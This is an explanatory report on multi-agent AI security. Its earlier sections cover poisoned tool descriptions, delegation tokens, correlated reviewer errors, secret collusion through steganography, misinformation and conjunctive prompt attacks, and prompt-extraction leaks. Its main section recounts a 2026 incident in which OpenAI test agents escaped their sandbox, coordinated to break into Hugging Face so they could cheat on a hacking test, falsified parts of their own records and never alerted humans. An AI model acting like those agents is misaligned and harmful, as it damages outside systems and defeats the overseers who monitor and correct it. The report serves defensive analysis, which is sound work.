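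Microsoft treats this as a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through a component from an outside supplier. The tool's code may be clean, so a scan for malicious code can miss the attack. A hostile server can also use its tool descriptions to change how an agent uses tools from other, trusted servers. Jing and colleagues add that descriptions can bias an agent's choice of tool before any tool has run.

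Microsoft reports 99 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws) for MCP-related software in 2025. The figure covers all kinds of flaws, so it is not a count of poisoned descriptions or of attacks. Researchers have also begun to test the protocol systematically. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes MCP-SafetyBench, which covers 20 types of attack on servers, host programs and users.

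Microsoft advises owners to treat tool descriptions as code. They should verify who published a tool, scan its description for hidden instructions and lock the approved version so that the supplier cannot later change the text unnoticed. The drawback is that someone has to review every update.

### Proof of identity

For high-risk systems, Microsoft recommends that each agent receive a cryptographic credential when its owner sets it up and attach proof of identity to every message. An orchestrator can then reject an impostor or an agent that claims a rank it was never given. The owner has to issue, check and withdraw these credentials, and Microsoft warns that adding them to a finished system is much more expensive than designing them in.

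Proof of identity would not have stopped the attack on the shop, because the research agent, the planner and the coding agent were all genuine and each would have signed its message correctly.

### Tokens that narrow at each handoff

A delegation token is a signed digital pass that lists what its holder may do. When an agent delegates a task, it issues a new token that can grant the same permissions or fewer, but never more. If *S*₀ is the set of actions that the owner allows and *S*ₙ is the set that remains after *n* handoffs, then:

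*S*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀

Existing standards do only part of this. OAuth has an extension that records which agents have acted for whom, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the extension does not reduce the permissions at each step. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain trace a request back to the person who authorised it.

Several research designs try to fill the gap. In *AgentCap* (2026), each delegating agent signs the token it passes on. To validate a token, the system works back from the last agent to the first, checking that every signature is valid, no step widened the permissions and no token has been revoked. An owner who revokes the planner's token therefore also disables every token derived from it. *HDP* (2026) keeps a signed record of the human approval behind the chain. If a job later needs wider permissions,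 a new token replaces the old one and carries a signed link to it.

These checks take time. Some designs contact a central identity server at every handoff, and that server can become a bottleneck. *CAPMAS* (2026) avoids this with tokens whose permissions an agent can narrow without contacting the server. The service that receives the request makes the final check. *InterSAGE* (2026) reduces the work by comparing sets of permissions instead of running a small rules program at each step, as a rival scheme does.

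Narrowing also cannot prevent two agents from each using a permission meant to be used once. Suppose the owner allows the purchase of one software licence and the planner gives two sub-agents each a token for it. Both tokens are valid and neither is too broad, yet the sub-agents may buy two licences. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* concludes that such cases need a way to decide which agent holds the remaining unit.

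In the attack on the shop, the outcome depends on what the planner permits in the coding agent's token. If the token allows any command on the test machine, the attacker's program runs with a valid token, although the program cannot reach the live website. If the token allows the agent only to install one named version of the library, the machine blocks the program.

### Least privilege and fixed plans

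Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its job requires. The coding agent could work on an isolated machine with no customer records or stored passwords. This limits the damage from a hijacking but doesn't prevent one, and the data the job requires remains exposed. In Triedman and colleagues' tests of data theft on Crew AI, systems that ran entirely on GPT-4o leaked user data in 27 percent of runs when the attack came from a web page and in 37 percent when it came from a local file. Stricter permissions also cause legitimate jobs to stop more often because an agent lacks something it needs.

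A stronger approach separates the plan from untrusted data. The planner writes the steps from the owner's request alone, before any agent opens a web page. Text from the web can then fill gaps in the plan, such as a version number, but cannot add a step or trigger a call to another agent. Jing and colleagues list CaMeL, a 2025 design, among defences that enforce such boundaries through the system's structure rather than through instructions to the model. In the shop example, the false error message would still keep the research agent from getting the guide, but the planner could not respond by ordering the coding agent to run a download.

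Fixing the plan in advance makes the system less able to adapt. Triedman and colleagues note that much of the value of multi-agent systems comes from trying another approach when something fails, which is the behaviour their attack exploits. The shop's owner also wants the agents to learn the upgrade steps from the web. A fixed plan can't include those steps because they aren't known yet, but accepting new steps from a web page exposes the system to the attacker again. One compromise is to let the planner add steps freely but require the owner's approval for any new step that runs a program.

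### Why paraphrasing loses the scope

Suppose the owner asks for a library upgrade everywhere except on the checkout page. The planner shortens this to "upgrade the library across the site" and issues a token for the whole site. Every signature is correct and every later token is narrower than the one before, but the coding agent is now allowed to change the checkout page. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that cryptography can stop later agents from widening a scope, but the choice of that scope may still depend on a model. If the model has read hostile text, the attacker may have influenced the choice.

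*CAPMAS* argues that software cannot work out the exact minimum permissions for every request, because no finite list of permissions covers everything people can ask for in ordinary language. Its design looks up the closest permissions on a prepared list, which takes less computation than asking a large model but can still select too much or too little.

Even when a token has the right scope, that scope can be hard to compare with the next token's. A system can easily establish that permission to read one file is narrower than permission to read its folder, but it is much harder to establish whether "fix the payment form" is narrower than "improve the checkout page". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that narrowing requires an ordering of scopes that differs between fields. *AI Identity* adds that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so a service may be unable to detect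 that a handoff widened one.

Paraphrasing also makes provenance labels less useful. If the research agent reads five pages and writes a paragraph in its own words, no phrase can be attributed to a single page. A cautious system can mark the whole paragraph as untrusted, along with everything the planner writes from it, but it will soon block most of the legitimate work too. Yang and colleagues list preserving intent, scope and origin through such rewriting as an open problem.

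A very detailed token would leave a model less to interpret, but the owner still has to understand what it permits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds no settled way to describe a task precisely enough for a machine to enforce the description and clearly enough for a person to understand it. An owner asked to approve two hundred file permissions may well accept them all without reading them.

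## What can go wrong when agents coordinate or decide as a group?

An owner too busy to read every request can have several agents review requests instead. In the online shop, three reviewer agents might inspect each new software package before the coding agent installs it. Such a group can fail even if each reviewer would pass a test alone. The reviewers may all make the same mistake, or a dishonest one may swing the vote. Some attacks also combine pieces that are harmless separately, so no single reviewer finds a reason to object.

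### When reviewers share their mistakes

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10 percent of malicious packages, and one objection is enough to block a package. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same malicious package is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If they run on one model or rely on one poisoned web page, they may all miss the same packages, and the chance can rise to 10 percent, the same as with a single reviewer.

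A simple model covers the cases in between. Let *p* be the chance that one reviewer misses a package, and let *r* be the correlation between any two reviewers' misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If the reviewers behave as one with probability *r* and independently the rest of the time, the chance that all three miss is:

*P* = *rp* + (1 − *r*)*p*³

When *p* is 10 percent, a correlation of only 0.2 raises *P* from 0.1 percent to 2.1 percent.

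Measured correlations between language models are much higher than that, even when the models come from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In the simple model, 7.7 percent of malicious packages would get past all three reviewers at a correlation of 0.77. This figure is only an illustration, because forecasting errors differ from missed attacks.

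Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more alike in their mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

Voting does not reliably help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was sometimes outvoted. The study recommends using better individual models or grounding answers in reliable source material. For the shop, one of the three reviewers could be an ordinary program that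 compares each package with an approved list, since its mistakes would probably differ from those of the other reviewers.

### Secret collusion

Agents also stop being independent if they coordinate in private. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) describes two or more agents communicating in a way that other agents cannot detect. They can do this through steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking content. If two of the shop's reviewers colluded like this, the planner would count two separate approvals when there was really only one.

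Such collusion may not be apparent from the agents' messages. Matching verdicts do not prove it either because, as Yang and colleagues note, a shared model, prompt or source can also produce them.

*Colosseum* (2026) therefore audits both what agents write and what they do. It studies agents that share a message board and a common goal, where some may form a coalition to pursue a different goal. As a real case, it cites a report by the AI evaluator METR on the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The auditor first turns the common goal into a score that depends on how well the agents' choices fit together. Regret is the gap between the best possible score and the group's actual score. If the best score is 100 and the group reaches 80, the regret is 20, and the auditor can check whether a coalition's choices caused the loss.

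An auditor who looks only at messages may flag agents that discuss a plot but never act on it, while one who looks only at actions may mistake incompetence for collusion. Measuring regret requires a task with a clear goal and no long delays between choices and results. A job such as "improve the website" has no known best score to measure regret against.

### How many dishonest members can a group tolerate?

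Suppose the shop switches to majority voting because single objections keep blocking harmless packages. Three honest and independent reviewers, each with a 10 percent miss rate, let a malicious package through 2.8 percent of the time. If the attacker controls one reviewer and makes it approve everything, the package gets through when either of the other two misses it, which happens 19 percent of the time. A single honest reviewer would do better, at 10 percent. Under the old rule, where one objection blocks a package, both honest reviewers would have to miss it, which happens 1 percent of the time. But the dishonest reviewer could then block every legitimate upgrade.

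In a debate, a malicious agent can also change how the others vote. Yang and colleagues cite persuasion experiments in which one agent steered otherwise benign participants. In its route-finding experiment, Anthropic found that the damage a lying agent does depends partly on which model evaluates its claims.

The voting figures assume that a trustworthy program collects the votes. Without one, the agents have to reach agreement by exchanging messages, and a dishonest agent can tell different members different things. Computer scientists call such arbitrary misbehaviour a Byzantine fault. In the classical result, *n* agents can tolerate *f* faulty ones only if:

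*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Seven agents can therefore tolerate two faulty ones but not three, which would take a group of ten.

The bound exists because up to *f* faulty agents may stay silent, so a group of *n* agents must be able to decide after hearing from only *n* − *f* of them. Any two sets of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members. At least one shared member needs to be honest, because a faulty agent could support one decision in the first set and the opposite decision in the second. So *n* − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1, which means *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. With seven agents and two liars, any two sets of five share at least three members, so at least one shared member is honest. With three liars among the seven, two sets of four may share only one member, who may be a liar.

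Open membership undermines this guarantee because an attacker can add members. Suppose two of seven agents are malicious and each starts a helper that also gets a vote. The group now has nine members, four of them malicious, but it would need thirteen to tolerate four. Yang and colleagues argue that any claim that a system can tolerate a certain share of malicious agents is incomplete unless the system defines who counts as a member and how new agents inherit trust. Of the 44 evaluations they audited, 42 kept membership fixed. The other two let agents start new agents, but only under a single administrator.

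Correlated errors can push the number of faulty agents past the bound even if no new agents join. If four of the seven agents run on the same model, one text that fools the model may make all four faulty at once. Even within the bound, the protocol guarantees only that the honest agents will agree. If five honest agents have all read the same false web page, the protocol will help them agree on the false answer.

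Some defences weight each agent's influence by its record. They need stable identities, because otherwise an agent could escape a bad record by rejoining under a new name. Yang and colleagues add that reducing an agent's influence does not remove the evidence it has already planted in stored memory or past decisions.

### How true statements can mislead a group

An attacker can influence a vote among agents by controlling what they read, without controlling any of the voters. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a social media feed using posts about six real news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. A team of attacking agents chose true posts and arranged them to suggest a false connection between events. Several fake accounts then published them. Honest analyst agents read the feed and reported what they thought had happened.

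The analysts accepted the false story an average of 74.4 percent of the time across eight proprietary models and 70.6 percent across six open ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most resistant, accepting it 42.4 percent of the time, and the older Claude 3 Haiku was the least, at 91.5 percent. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the acceptance rate by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points in the two open models tested this way, perhaps because searching harder for an explanation makes a model more likely to find the one the attacker prepared.

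Hu and colleagues then added a second check, either a majority vote among the analysts or an AI judge that read their reports and could consult the original posts. Both accepted the false story well over half the time, although the judge did so slightly less often. A majority vote is more accurate than its individual voters only if they are usually right. If five independent analysts were each fooled 74.4 percent of the time, a majority would be fooled about 89 percent of the time.

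Coordination also helped the attackers. With the Charlie Hebdo posts, the full team succeeded 77 percent of the time, compared with 26.8 percent for a single model doing the whole job.

Filtering out false statements would not stop this attack, because every post is true. Hu and colleagues suggest watching for sudden changes in an analyst's beliefs and checking whether the evidence supports each causal link, but they did not test any defence. The results come entirely from simulation. A real feed would also contain people disputing the story, which might make the attack harder.

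### Harmless pieces that combine into an attack

The same problem arises with instructions. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests an attack that combines an innocent-looking phrase in the user's request with a hidden addition to the standing instructions of one agent, which an outside supplier might provide. An orchestrator splits the request among different agents, and the attack works only if the piece containing the phrase reaches the altered agent.

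The researchers ran the system with neither part, each part alone, and both. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack took effect, in the setting where the phrase most influenced where the orchestrator sent the request.

| Parts present | GPT-5-mini | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Phrase only | 5% | 4% |
| Altered instructions only | 3% | 3% |
| Both | 73% | 69% |

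These controls are good evidence that the combination causes the effect. Routing also matters, because the rate for GPT-5-mini fell to 22 percent when the phrase did not influence routing. The combination's effect looks harder to isolate in the study's smaller models. With one of them, the altered instructions alone appear to have set off the attack in up to half of the runs.

Models that screen individual messages for attacks caught some of the simpler versions, but they did much worse once the researchers optimised the placement of the two parts. Limiting each agent to an approved list of tools reduced the attack's success rate for GPT-5-mini from 73 to 62 percent. Giving each agent only its own piece of the request reduced it only to 58 percent, because the altered agent still received the piece it needed. Arif and colleagues suggest that a defence should track text across agents and consider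 the route it takes, but they did not test one.

The test simulated the whole system, including the router. A run counted as a success if the altered agent printed a particular marker, whether or not the agent could have done any damage. The test may therefore understate the value of the tool list, which is meant to stop harmful actions and cannot stop an agent from printing the marker.

### Private facts assembled from several agents

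Answers that are harmless separately can also breach privacy when combined. Suppose the shop sells medical devices. One agent can match customer numbers to names, and another can match customer numbers to purchases. Someone who questions both can learn that a named customer has bought a heart monitor.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) used 119 invented scenarios to test whether an attacker could piece together a sensitive fact from several agents' answers. Each agent held part of the data, and an attacking agent questioned them in turn. Some combinations of answers revealed a sensitive fact, while others were useful and harmless, so a defence that refused every question would score badly. The table shows the results for three models.

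| Defence | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31–39% | 64–76% |
| Each agent guesses what the questioner is after | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents pool their records and vote, and any one can refuse | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The blocking range in the first row covers Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that guessed the questioner's purpose worked well against attackers, but they also refused many people with a legitimate reason to ask. Pooling the records let agents do more of their useful work, because each agent could see what the questioner had already learned from the others.

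The pooled record gathers the fragments that the system had kept apart in one place, so anyone who can read it may no longer need to question the agents. An attacker who asks each question under a different name might also avoid building up a suspicious history. Since one vote is enough to refuse, a single malicious agent could block everyone.

Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for combining the answers, so their results are close to a worst case. A real attacker would first have to work out which agents held the useful pieces.

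### Leaks that never reach the final answer

An owner who checks only the final answer can miss private data that agents have passed to one another. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured this in 1,000 test scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. They ran each scenario with a single agent and with a coordinator that gave work to a second agent. The tests used five models from 2024.

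AgentLeak reports that adding a second agent reduced the share of runs in which the final answer contained data it should not have, from 43.2 percent to 27.2 percent. But the messages between the two agents leaked data in 68.8 percent of runs, and their shared memory did in 46.7 percent. In 41.7 percent of all runs, data leaked internally but the final answer was clean. AgentLeak describes this figure as the share of violations that a check of the output misses, but its denominator includes runs with no leak. Among only the runs that leaked, the share is about 60 percent.

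For these figures, El Yagoubi and colleagues counted a leak whenever one agent gave another a private detail that the task did not require, even if no outsider saw it. A typical scenario had 29 private details, of which the task needed three. Messages between agents leaked private details in 69.3 percent of runs with no attacker and 66.3 percent of runs with the strongest kind of attacker, so most of the problem was ordinary oversharing. Oversharing becomes a security problem when an attacker gains control of an agent or can read its messages, because there is more to steal.

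Filtering the output does not help with internal leaks. In a separate set of scenarios without attackers, a filter cut leaks in final answers from 48 percent to 1 percent but left internal leaks at 31 percent. An instruction to respect privacy reduced internal leaks only to 29 percent.

The researchers also built a prototype that removed unneeded details from messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 percent, but task completion fell from 78.6 to 73.9 percent. Most of the lost tasks required agents to share private data for a good reason. The prototype depends on a list of what each task requires, which human experts prepared for the test. It did not cover data that agents send to outside tools. In a smaller test, 62 to 86 percent of scenarios leaked private data that way, depending on the model.

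The system's design can also leak. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) presents MASLeak, an attack by an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the final answers. It tries to recover the number of agents, their instructions and tools, and the connections between them. A competitor could use this information to copy the product, and an attacker could use it to find the agent with the most useful permissions.

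MASLeak averaged 70 to 82 percent, depending on the model, on 810 systems that the researchers generated for the test. The score combines several measures of how closely the recovered design matched the real one, so it is not the share of systems broken. Earlier attacks designed for single agents scored below 10 percent, which fits Jia and colleagues' finding that such attacks often fail when they must pass through a coordinator. MASLeak also scored 79 percent on ten public applications that the researchers ran on their own machines, and 81 percent on ten that they had built for Coze, a live commercial platform. The researchers did not attack any other company's product.

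The systems already kept their internal messages hidden from users and showed each agent only the output of the agents directly before it. Adding warnings to the agents' instructions and markers around untrusted text lowered the attack's scores only modestly. For example, MASLeak recovered an agent's standing instructions word for word 62 percent of the time without these defenses and 46 to 48 percent of the time with them. Two detectors missed 82 and 72 percent of the attacks, because the agents' replies still read like normal work. Owners should therefore assume that a determined user can learn what the agents' instructions contain, and keep passwords and other secrets out of them.

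## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and they attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, without direction from any outside criminal. OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents.

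For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

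An ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to capture a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no access to the open internet. But the agents all downloaded software packages from the same internal store, and they came into contact with each other through it.

### Warnings in May, June and early July

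On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the store into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

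On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym tasks gained administrator control of the store. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

The agents' heavy use of the store crashed it late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had administrator control. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement store. According to OpenAI, the incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

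### The campaign of 8 to 13 July

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and started new message boards in the rebuilt store. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package store and took over a machine a customer was renting from a cloud company. From there, they entered Hugging Face's systems by using login details left exposed online and exploiting flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets.

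The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker (a program that processes datasets) to having administrative access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By the end, they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files from them and estimated that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board.

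Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its summary, quoted by the security expert Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. These actions cover four and a half days and include work on the rented machine, but the agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. A daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates 7,677 of the actions to 11 July.

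At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they do not know why. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

The agents did little damage to customers compared with the access they had gained. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. The company found no effect on other customers' models or datasets.

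### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. The company had used AI to detect and analyse the attack, and had concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but it did not know which model the agents ran on. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July.

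On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI led responders to agents breaking into the company's research systems. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs that day, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to a break-in on its systems. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in evidence from that break-in. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

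Schneier asked why US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the incident to the internet worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped. A reader replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the 1988 case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

### What did the agents gain from one another?

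The message board let hundreds of agents use what one agent had discovered. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them. The next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server return confidential files. Another agent repeated the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them took part. Information also passed between agents running on the two different models. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used a stolen credential from the board to read protected data.

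The agents also organised themselves. The agent that started the main board had posted a request for help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget arrived, and the first agent passed on its notes. The second agent became an orchestrator, a role OpenAI had never given it. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to it.

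Agents could claim a job, ask others to wait or veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. In one case, an agent wanted to email a dataset's owner from an account it had found on the rented machine but dropped the idea when another agent objected. In another, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead.

Agents had no way to prove who had written a message on the board. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. Nineteen of them published keys, and they signed 429 messages that day. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

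Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. An agent normally stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot find out how the scoring program handles it. But one agent can submit early and arrange for the others to receive information about what happens next. Coordinators recruited agents for such experiments, mostly ones with little computing budget left. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its attempt was already worthless, but the result could save hundreds of others. In a different experiment, an agent tried something that risked a permanent crash and sent no more messages. The others concluded that it was dead and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

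Wijk and colleagues judge that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably could not have reached some of the group's results. The clearest case is the experiments that sacrificed an agent, because a lone agent would have had no other agent to pass the result to. It is harder to measure how much interaction contributed to the attack as a whole. Individual agents were already very capable, and on 9 July two of them independently gained full control of the machines that hosted their sandboxes. Neither report describes a comparison run with the same agents but no message board. The investigators also note that some of the coordination may have distracted agents from their goals, and the group never found a general way to fool the scoring program during the period they studied.

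Being in a group also seems to have made the agents less restrained. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, noting "task impossible, peers doing it". In about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

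### Why did they attack Hugging Face?

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its programs cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board.

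Training had made the problem worse. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their environment to get round obstacles, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Agents had also improvised ways to communicate during training. The overall rate of this communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

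The attack was unnecessary even for cheating. Within hours of the main board's creation, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They held back from submitting the flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to check their transcripts for the method they had used. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make a false success look genuine.

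The published accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face both say the agents were trying to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 had expressed interest in the scoring program, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scoring program was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or earlier records were the main motive for about 30 percent. An AI model made these classifications and the investigators did not check them in detail, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that most agents had both motives. If the ranking is right, storing the answers more securely would have removed only part of the reason to attack.

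The two reports also differ on whether agents managed to falsify the records of their own actions. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of their collection, in which an agent had falsified part of the record. All of these cases were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested they were trying to fool the scoring program rather than people. The reports appeared on the same day, and neither resolves the disagreement.

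OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The number of agents that cheated together set the incident apart, but the cheating itself was less unusual. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that all five leading models it tested had tried to cheat on its hacking tests, at rates between 8 and 14 percent. In about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, the model attacked a system other than the intended target.

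### How complete is the evidence?

Wijk and colleagues had six days on site over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They could not investigate the messages in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, among other things. The investigators say that, except where their report notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions.

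The investigators' data improved with each visit. The roughly 285 transcripts available on the second visit covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity by OpenAI's estimate, while the final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90 percent. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators noticed no specific lies from the agents reading the transcripts, but could not rule out that those agents had been deceptive.

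### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI had switched off several of its usual safeguards to test the models' full hacking ability. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous requests, the standing instructions to stay within bounds that commercial models receive, or the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

OpenAI later applied the reviewing model to records of the incident and reports that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. In another preliminary experiment, the standing instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99 percent. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

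These claims are plausible, but they rest on OpenAI's own tests, which it ran after it knew what to look for. The independent investigation did not cover the safeguards, although Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. Responders had already connected the agents' messages to ExploitGym on 27 June, but they let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

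## How fast are AI-driven attacks, and how much of the speed comes from AI?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took under 13 hours to get from one program to administrative control of several clusters. Criminals who direct their own attacks are often faster. In 2025 they took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first computer or account they broke into, and one took 27 seconds. Security companies often attribute this speed to AI, but their averages do not separate its effect from those of ordinary automation and better-organised crime. There is better evidence of AI's contribution from a few individual attacks in which investigators could examine what the agents did.

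### How security companies measure speed

Time to exploit is the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it, though reports start counting at different points. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) counts from the publication of a proof of concept, which is sample code that exploits the flaw. Between January and June 2026, 88 percent of the attacks CrowdStrike saw on flaws with published code came within 48 hours of the code's release. The figure excludes flaws with no public code. It also counts attacks rather than flaws, so a few frequently attacked flaws could account for much of it.

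On 29 April 2026, a researcher published code for CopyFail, a flaw that lets someone with limited access to a Linux computer take full control of it. A group linked to Belarus used it against a Ukrainian government body just over 20 hours later. However, about 94 percent of the activity that CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours was testing with the public code, so heavy early activity does not necessarily mean many attacks.

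Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures time to exploitation from the release of the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean of −7 days for 2025, so exploitation began a week before the patch on average. A few very early attacks could produce a negative mean even if attackers usually exploited flaws after the patch. For example, the mean would also be −7 if they exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it.

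Attackers seem to be using more zero-days, flaws they exploit before a patch exists. According to CrowdStrike's August report, zero-day exploitation rose 42 percent from 2024 to 2025. In February, however, CrowdStrike (2026) had said that attackers exploited 42 percent of vulnerabilities before public disclosure. The shared number suggests that one of the two statements is a mistake.

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and the first lateral movement, which is the spread to other machines or accounts. CrowdStrike's 29-minute average for 2025 covers only financially motivated criminals, not government spies. The company calls this 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

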